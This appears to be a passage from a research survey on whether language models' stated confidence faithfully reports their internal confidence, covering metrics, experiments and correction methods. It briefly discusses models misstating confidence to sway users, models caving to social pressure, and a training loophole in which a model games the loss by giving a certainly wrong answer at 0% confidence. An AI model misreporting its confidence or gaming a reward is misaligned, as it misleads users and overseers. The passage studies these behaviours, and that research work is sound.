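Causal dependence is the best standard for deciding whether a number is a report at all. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still reports the temperature, because its reading depends on the temperature. A number painted on the wall doesn't, even on a day when it is right. The other standards describe the quality of the report. A consistent mapping lets a reader recover the internal value, and agreement in value lets the reader take the number literally. The number must also depend on the right state. A confidence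 rating that depends on the model's readiness to commit to an answer would be a faithful report of that readiness, but not of the chance that the answer is right.

### Measuring decisiveness against consistency

The most widely used measure of faithfulness rests on agreement in value. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into its assertions *A* and calculated

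faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|,

where *n* is the number of assertions. Decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability that a reader would give the assertion judging only by the response. Confidence, conf(*A*), is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict it. Another language model, Gemini Ultra, judged both.

Suppose a response states a film's release date without hedging (decisiveness 1.0) and names its director with a hedge (0.6). If 18 of the 20 new answers are compatible with the date and 12 with the director, the two gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the faithfulness is 0.95. If the response had also named the director without hedging, the second gap would have been 0.4 and the faithfulness 0.75.

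A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for models that are usually confident. A model that never hedges and gives consistent answers 80% of the time would score 0.8. The researchers therefore sorted answers into ten confidence levels and averaged the levels' scores with equal weight, a measure they call cMFG. A model that never hedges scores *v* at confidence *v*, so its cMFG is the average of *v* between 0 and 1, or 0.5.

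They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Adding four example answers raised GPT-4's score to 0.63 on the same questions but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. On the other set, no method scored above 0.59. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence.

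The baseline of 0.5 is too low. If a model hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, its gap at confidence *v* would be |0.5 − *v*|. This averages 0.25, for a cMFG of 0.75. A model could therefore score higher than every result in the study without using any information about its own state. However, the scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer (about 10% when the prompt asked for hedges), and declining can be a faithful response to doubt.

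The measure also has the same weakness as sampling frequency. If a model is unsure of its best guess but gives it every time, the formula counts an appropriate hedge as an error.

Later studies applied the same approach more widely. *MetaFaith* (2025) covers more models and question types, and offers prompts designed to bring a model's wording closer to its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the formula sentence by sentence, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines confidence throughout long passages of reasoning. Progress has been limited, and Yona and colleagues still described faithful uncertainty as an unbridged gap in 2026.

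### When an unfaithful number is dishonest

Dishonesty requires at least that the process producing a false statement draws on information that contradicts it, and that the statement serves to create a false belief. So a speaker who says something false isn't lying if they have no better information, and an unfaithful number isn't dishonest merely because a better one exists somewhere in the network.

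In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the document that describes how its models should behave, the model's instructions forbid the word "delve", and a user asks whether the word is forbidden. The model may decline to answer, but it should not say "No", because that would contradict an instruction it can read and is following. By contrast, when a model states 95% and a probe reads 0.60, the process that produces the stated number may never use the information behind the 0.60.

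An unfaithful number can therefore be an ordinary defect, like a fuel gauge with a broken wire. Conversely, a model could choose a faithful "60%" to mislead, for instance if it had learned that a particular user takes 60% to mean "no".

Intent is hard to attribute to a network, but we can observe one of its usual signs. If a model misstates its confidence to affect the listener, the misstatement should change with what the listener wants, knows or can check.

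### Pressure from the audience

Few experiments have tested this, and they have not settled the main question. Zhang and colleagues placed criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the model's token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect those probabilities in its rating did not significantly help.

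Irrelevant text had the same kind of effect as criticism and approval, so social pressure isn't needed to explain the rise. The added text also came before the model answered, so it could have changed the token probabilities as well as the rating, and a change in either could weaken the correlation between them. The request for a rating seems less likely to have changed the probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, accuracy didn't change, and in instruction-tuned models none of their measures of the token probabilities changed significantly.

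*Reasoning Shift* (2026) held more of the text constant. The researchers took passages of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and inserted a request for confidence. On average, the same passages received higher ratings when the prompt contained additional context than when it was plain. This is good evidence that context can change the rating of the same reasoning, but the context came before the reasoning, so the network may have evaluated the reasoning differently.

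Social pressure can change what a model answers. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted questions by a measure of the model's internal certainty. Under aggressive pressure to conform, Qwen2.5 gave in more than 60% of the time even when this measure was close to 1. This result concerns answers, though, and a model that repeats a group's wrong answer might still state low confidence in it.

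None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an incentive or an audience while holding an internal measure fixed. A better experiment would apply the pressure after the answer, as in the protocol for detecting a scale effect. Suppose the internal reading at the end of the answer is 0.60, and the model's stated confidence is 70% in a neutral copy of the conversation, 71% in a copy where the user adds an irrelevant remark, and 88% in a copy where the user writes "I really hope you're sure about this".

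The extra 17 points must arise after the answer. Researchers would then need to read the model's internal confidence again just before it gives the rating. If that reading has also risen, the remark may have led the network to re-evaluate its answer. If it hasn't, only the stated number has risen, and the report is unfaithful under pressure.

That still wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the model might have learned that confident replies tend to follow encouraging messages. To test this, researchers could tell the model in some trials that the user will see the correct answer immediately, and in others that the user will never see it. If stated confidence rose only when the user would never see the answer, the rise would be much harder to explain as a habit of tone.

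### What the companies ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Two of its honesty requirements, quoted by meaningalignment in *Model Integrity and Character*, bear on stated confidence. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and it should try to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. According to another passage, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves as well as about the world.

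OpenAI's current Model Spec, published in October 2026, is built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

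Anthropic's first requirement concerns whether Claude's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, and the second concerns whether that internal confidence is calibrated. If Claude faithfully states a miscalibrated internal confidence, it meets the first requirement but not the second. If it says "I am 95% sure" when its internal confidence is 0.60, and such answers are right 95% of the time, it gives users an accurate idea of the risk but misreports its internal confidence. OpenAI's value, as summarised, would also rule out the second case, since the model would be concealing what it is uncertain about.

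Neither company's wording settles how to treat a model whose stated number doesn't draw on any internal confidence. Such a model doesn't meet the aim of describing itself truthfully, but this may be a training problem for its developers to fix rather than dishonesty.

### From test results to a verdict

Four results are enough for most verdicts:

- **Order:** the stated numbers follow the internal magnitude from answer to answer, among similar questions as well as overall, and almost as closely as repeated ratings follow each other.
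- **Cause:** changing the internal state within its natural range moves the number more than a control change does.
- **Value:** the stated and internal values match at each level.
- **Accuracy:** the internal values, measured without a correctness probe, match how often the answers are right.

| Order | Cause | Value | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fault found |
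| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Internal miscalibration |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mapping distortion |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Mapping distortion and internal miscalibration |
| Weak | Yes | Either | Either | Partly unfaithful report that also depends on something else |
| Yes | No | Either | Either | Probably an unfaithful report that follows a correlated signal |
| No | Only for unnaturally large changes | Either | Either | Unfaithful report in ordinary use |
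| No | No | Either | Either | Unfaithful report |
| Yes | Not tested | Either | Either | Undecided between a real report and a correlated signal |

The sixth verdict is only probable, because a network may have a backup route from the state to the number. Researchers should change the state everywhere they can find it before they accept that the number doesn't depend on the state.

Researchers can't always tell which fault a gap shows. If the internal magnitude barely varies, they can't test whether the stated values rank the answers in the same order, and they need questions of more varied difficulty. If two reasonable ways of measuring the internal magnitude rank the answers differently, the statement may match one quantity and not the other, so researchers must first decide which one it is meant to report. If a company releases only a model's text, outsiders can measure calibration and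 consistency but can't directly test whether the internal magnitude affects the statement.

### Two imagined cases

A model answers 1,000 history questions and states its confidence in each answer. To measure its internal confidence, researchers show it each answer in a separate copy of the conversation and record the probability it assigns to "true". The answers fall into four groups of 250.

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Right answers |
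|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 80% |

The rank correlation between stated and internal confidence is 0.85, close to the 0.90 between repeated ratings. When the researchers take hidden states from answers with an internal confidence of 0.90 and insert them after answers with an internal confidence of 0.50, the average rating rises from 82% to 94%. Swapping states between answers at 0.50 changes the average rating by one percentage point. The model passes the order and cause tests but fails the value and accuracy tests, so it has both a distorted mapping and internal miscalibration.

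The average stated confidence is 85%, the average internal confidence is 60% and the accuracy is 50%. Of the 35 points of overconfidence, 25 arise in the report and 10 in the internal confidence. This split depends on how the internal confidence is measured. If rephrasing the true-or-false question lowered every internal reading by 0.10, the readings would match the accuracy, and all 35 points would count as mapping distortion. The evidence that some distortion exists is more secure, because the distortion would disappear only if a rephrasing raised every internal reading to the stated confidence, including the lowest readings from 0.30 to 0.70.

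A second model answers 1,000 geography questions.

| Questions | Number | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known places | 500 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| Obscure places, answer strongly favoured | 250 | 0.80 | 50% | 80% |
| Obscure places, answer weakly favoured | 250 | 0.20 | 50% | 20% |

This model's stated confidence does not faithfully report its internal confidence, even though it is perfectly calibrated (half of the answers stated at 50% are right) and has a correlation of 0.69 with the internal confidence. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between well-known and obscure places. Among the obscure places, the stated number is always 50%, and inserting the hidden state from an answer with an internal confidence of 0.80 after an answer with an internal confidence of 0.20 does not change it. The stated confidence also loses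 information. It separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the internal confidence.

A score based only on agreement in value would rank the geography model above the history model. The average gap between stated and internal confidence is 0.15 for the geography model and 0.25 for the history model, which gives faithfulness scores of 0.85 and 0.75. However, a reader could convert all of the history model's stated numbers back into internal confidence, but could not do this for the geography model's "50%".

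## Correcting the stated number

A correction works only if it suits the fault, so the choice should follow the verdict.

| Fault | Suitable correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping distortion | A curve that converts the stated numbers, or a better scale | Internal readings, or questions with known answers |
| Internal miscalibration | A curve fitted to accuracy, or training on accuracy | Questions with known answers |
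| Unfaithful report | A direct reading of the internal magnitude, or training that makes the number depend on it | Access to the network |

If the network has no information about which of its answers are wrong, none of these corrections can supply it.

### Recalibration curves

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged. Researchers record its stated confidence on questions with known answers, fit an increasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, and apply the curve to new answers. They test the curve on questions they did not use for fitting.

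Isotonic regression fits the best staircase that never goes down. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

logit(corrected confidence) = *a* · logit(stated confidence) + *b*.

The imagined history model shows the effect. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, a Platt curve gives these values.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 24% |
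| 82% | 40% | 38% |
| 91% | 60% | 58% |
| 97% | 80% | 81% |

ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.02, while AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

This curve corrects both the mapping distortion and the internal miscalibration. The answers stated at 82% had an internal confidence of 0.50, so a corrected value near 40% describes the risk well but does not match the internal confidence. To recover the internal confidence, researchers would fit the curve to internal readings, which would turn 82% into 50%.

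Now suppose a model states 90% for every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its internal confidence is 0.95 for half the answers and 0.25 for the other half. The curve maps every 90% to 60%, which lowers ECE from 0.30 to 0. AUROC stays at 0.50 because the model stated the same number for both halves, so the curve can't recover the difference between 0.95 and 0.25.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found a real model close to this extreme. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.068 but an AUROC of only 0.509. A Platt curve lowered the ECE to 0.051 but could not raise the AUROC.

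Shen fitted curves for 11 models on two question sets, using 200 questions each time. Without the number *b*, a curve cannot move a stated confidence from above 50% to below 50%. For Gemma 3 1B, which answered about a quarter of the science questions correctly, the best curve without *b* lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while the Platt curve, which includes *b*, lowered it to 0.030. Isotonic regression did about as well on ECE but merged an average of 20 confidence levels into 5.

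Shen also tested whether one could use the corrected numbers to decide which answers to pass to a person. The aim was a statistical guarantee that no more than 20% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set met that standard.

A curve may also fail on kinds of question it was not fitted to. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that curves fitted to mathematics questions transfer better to some datasets and models than to others. A curve fitted to clean photographs made Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence worse on dark ones.

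A curve works best when a model's stated confidence ranks answers as well as its internal signal does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes such a forecasting model. A probe and the stated probability both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. An increasing curve could correct most of this miscalibration.

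Fitting a curve to the stated confidence can correct it better than intervening inside the network. Zhao and colleagues compared Platt scaling, which fits such a curve, with steering the components that inflate confidence, in four combinations of model and question set. Platt scaling gave expected calibration errors of 0.008 to 0.036, and the best steering gave 0.020 to 0.103.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

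A correction curve changes every stated 90% to the same number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, instead correct the confidence in each answer separately by asking the model about alternative answers. They suspect that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, it might give 60% confidence both to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

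Their method has the model generate rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate request. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If the model also gave 30% to 1985, the total would be 1.5 and the corrected confidence in 1980 would be 0.60 / 1.5, or 40%. In general,

corrected confidence = *f*(*c*₀) / max(1, *f*(*c*₀) + Σ *w*(*c*) · *f*(*c*)),

where *f* is the model's confidence in a claim, *c*₀ is the original answer and the sum covers the rivals. A separate small model sets the weight *w*, which is low for a rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict the original answer. The maximum stops the formula from raising confidence when the total is below 1, since the list may not contain the right answer.

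The requests must be separate because a model that rated all the candidates in one reply could use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 100%, which would hide the inconsistency.

The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. The table shows results for two of the models tested, on two sets of factual questions.

| Confidence | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
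|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

AUROC can rise because the divisor varies between answers and adds new information. DINCO used five distractors and five samples, which took 32% more computation than ten samples alone. For Qwen3-8B, even 100 samples did not match DINCO.

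However, the "original" confidence in this table is the probability of "yes" when the model judges its answer, not a number in its reply. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used numbers that GPT-4.1 wrote, DINCO's AUROC was 0.605, well below the 0.750 for agreement alone, though its ECE was still better, at 0.161.

The method also assumes that the model inflates its confidence in all the rival claims by about the same factor. The method can't detect a firm misconception. If a model gives 95% to a wrong birth year and almost nothing to the others, its confidence levels add up to about 100%, so the method doesn't correct its overconfidence.

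### Steering the statement towards an internal estimate

Miao and Ungar found that a model's internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence overlap only weakly. They therefore use a two-pass procedure that reads the accuracy signal and uses it to set the stated confidence.

1. The model receives a problem to solve. Before it starts writing, a probe estimates how often it would solve the problem correctly. An isotonic curve, fitted on separate questions, corrects the probe's estimate.
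2. In a separate request, the model states how confident it is that it could solve the problem. The researchers steer it during this reply, choosing a strength that should produce the probe's estimate on average.

To choose the strengths, they tried every value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on validation questions and recorded the average stated confidence for each. For example, if a strength of −0.5 gave an average of 40%, they used −0.5 when the probe's output was 0.40. They then averaged 50 steered ratings per question.

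| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the ratios in their results range from 3.4 to 10.6. The results cover one set of mathematics problems.

The method requires access to hidden states, a set of problems the model has attempted 50 times each, and a second pass with many samples. Because the probe reads the state before the model answers, the method gives every attempt at a problem the same confidence, whether the attempt is correct or mistaken.

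A program that already has the probe's reading could display it, and the main results don't show that steering does better. Steering makes the statement depend on the accuracy signal, but only through the probe and the program that sets the steering strength. Without them, the network's own report is as unfaithful as before.

### Training with a scoring rule

Training can change how the network itself produces the number. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, given the information that the model uses to set its stated confidence *q*. The expected Brier score, which training treats as a loss, is

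*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. A rule whose expected loss is lowest at the true probability is a proper scoring rule. When *p* is 0.60, the expected loss is 0.3625 for a stated 95% and 0.24 for a stated 60%.

The best *q* depends on the information the model uses. The imagined geography model states 50% for all obscure places, although its internal confidence of 0.80 or 0.20 matches its accuracy. If it uses only the obscurity of the place, 50% is the best it can state, with an expected loss of 0.25. Using its internal confidence would lower the loss to 0.16. The rule rewards a model for using its internal confidence, but it would reward the use of any other predictor of correctness in the same way.

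Training on this loss alone has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% and incur no loss. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by also rewarding correct answers:

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². It rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability.

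Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225 on average. That is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated a number.

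| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets | AUROC on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In a separate run on mathematics, the calibration reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. AUROC rose in both runs, so the stated numbers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a recalibration curve could not have achieved. The gains carried over only partly to new subjects, where ECE was still large at 0.21 and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

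The written analysis explains a small part of the improvement. Without it, the trained model's ECE was 0.09 on the original kind of question. Adding the analysis lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model trained only for correctness.

This kind of training barely changes the numbers that a model rarely states, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* adds a stage of fine-tuning before it. Each training example pairs a response with a target confidence. The target is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers use the same number of examples for each target value. They train the model to state low confidence in its wrong answers but not to imitate the reasoning behind them.

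When Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, this preparation lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. The preparation alone improved calibration on other subjects but lowered AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.61.

### A failed attempt and a rescue

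In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflected its accuracy over ten samples. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The target measures accuracy rather than consistency, so a question to which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times would have a target of 5%.

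Cacioli's preregistered plan included a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. But the rule removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The model learned to keep stating high confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, this result meant that the project should stop.

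In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets in random order reached only 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

The rescued model stated almost only 5% or 95%, presumably because 85% of its training targets were at those two ends. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, which a recalibration curve could correct. Accuracy was still down, at 49.7%, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence. A probe on the original model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence.

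The result comes from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory. But the explanation for the failure is convincing, because a model can't learn when to express doubt from examples that contain almost none.

### Prompting for faithful wording

*MetaFaith* uses instructions alone to improve a model's hedges. Another language model writes a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. The most successful version describes the answering model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges.

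The study measures faithfulness with cMFG, which compares how decisive an assertion sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. The table gives scores on questions about obscure subjects. The last two columns show results for the better of two prompt writers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Prompt with examples of hedges | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
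| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

*MetaFaith* reports improvements of up to 61% across its tests, and human judges preferred its responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

But the best score in the table is no higher than 0.75, which a model could get by hedging every answer equally. The prompts may have made the models hedge more without making them hedge more on their less consistent answers. A rise in the correlation between decisiveness and consistency would be better evidence, as would a test of whether hedges distinguish between answers to equally obscure questions.

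The same study found that methods designed to match confidence to correctness can lower faithfulness. One method, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it answers, lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

### More faithful, or only more predictive?

Training a model's stated confidence against the correctness of its answers does not directly reward faithfulness, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the internal one. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.50 on answers that are right 40% of the time. A scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating 40%. Unless training also lowers the internal confidence, the statement becomes more accurate but less faithful.

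*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses a different target from Cacioli's. It samples answers, adds hedges that match how often each assertion recurs, and fine-tunes the model on the result. If a wrong name appears in all ten samples, this method teaches the model to sound certain, whereas Cacioli's target would be 5%. Cacioli's target suits users who want to know the risk of error, while the sampling target suits researchers who want to know the model's state, provided that sampling frequency is a fair measure of that state.

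Training on correctness could still make reports more faithful as a side effect. If a network has a good internal estimate that its statements don't reflect, using that estimate is an effective way to reduce the loss. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some support for this, because confidence training greatly improved calibration while an overall measure of similarity between hidden states before and after training stayed close to 1 at every layer. The paper concludes that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. But the similarity measure could miss a change along the one direction that carries confidence, and it doesn't show which information the new statements use.

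A more direct approach is to train the model to state the confidence that a probe reads from its hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes this approach, using a probe that was better calibrated than the model's stated scores. The probe remained better calibrated on a second question set, where the stated scores' ECE more than doubled. Such a probe is still trained to predict whether answers are correct, so its readings may differ from the model's internal confidence. Adding a probe's error to the training loss, as in the number-comparison experiments, creates another problem because it also changes the hidden states.

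To find out what training changed, researchers should give the original and trained models the same questions and answers as fixed text. In each model, they should measure the stated confidence and an internal confidence that doesn't come from a correctness probe, then swap hidden states between answers.

| Change after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The internal readings stay the same, and swapping states now moves the stated number more, in the right direction | The report is more faithful |
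| The internal readings move closer to accuracy, and swapping moves the stated number as much as before | The internal confidence is better calibrated, and the report is as faithful as before |
| The stated number moves closer to accuracy, but swapping moves it no more than before | The statement predicts correctness better without being more faithful |

Damani et al. and Cacioli measured only the trained models' outputs, so their results can't distinguish these cases. The most useful answers for telling them apart are those the original model strongly favours but gets wrong. If the trained model states 30% confidence in these answers while its internal confidence stays at 90%, it has learned to predict its errors from something other than that internal confidence.
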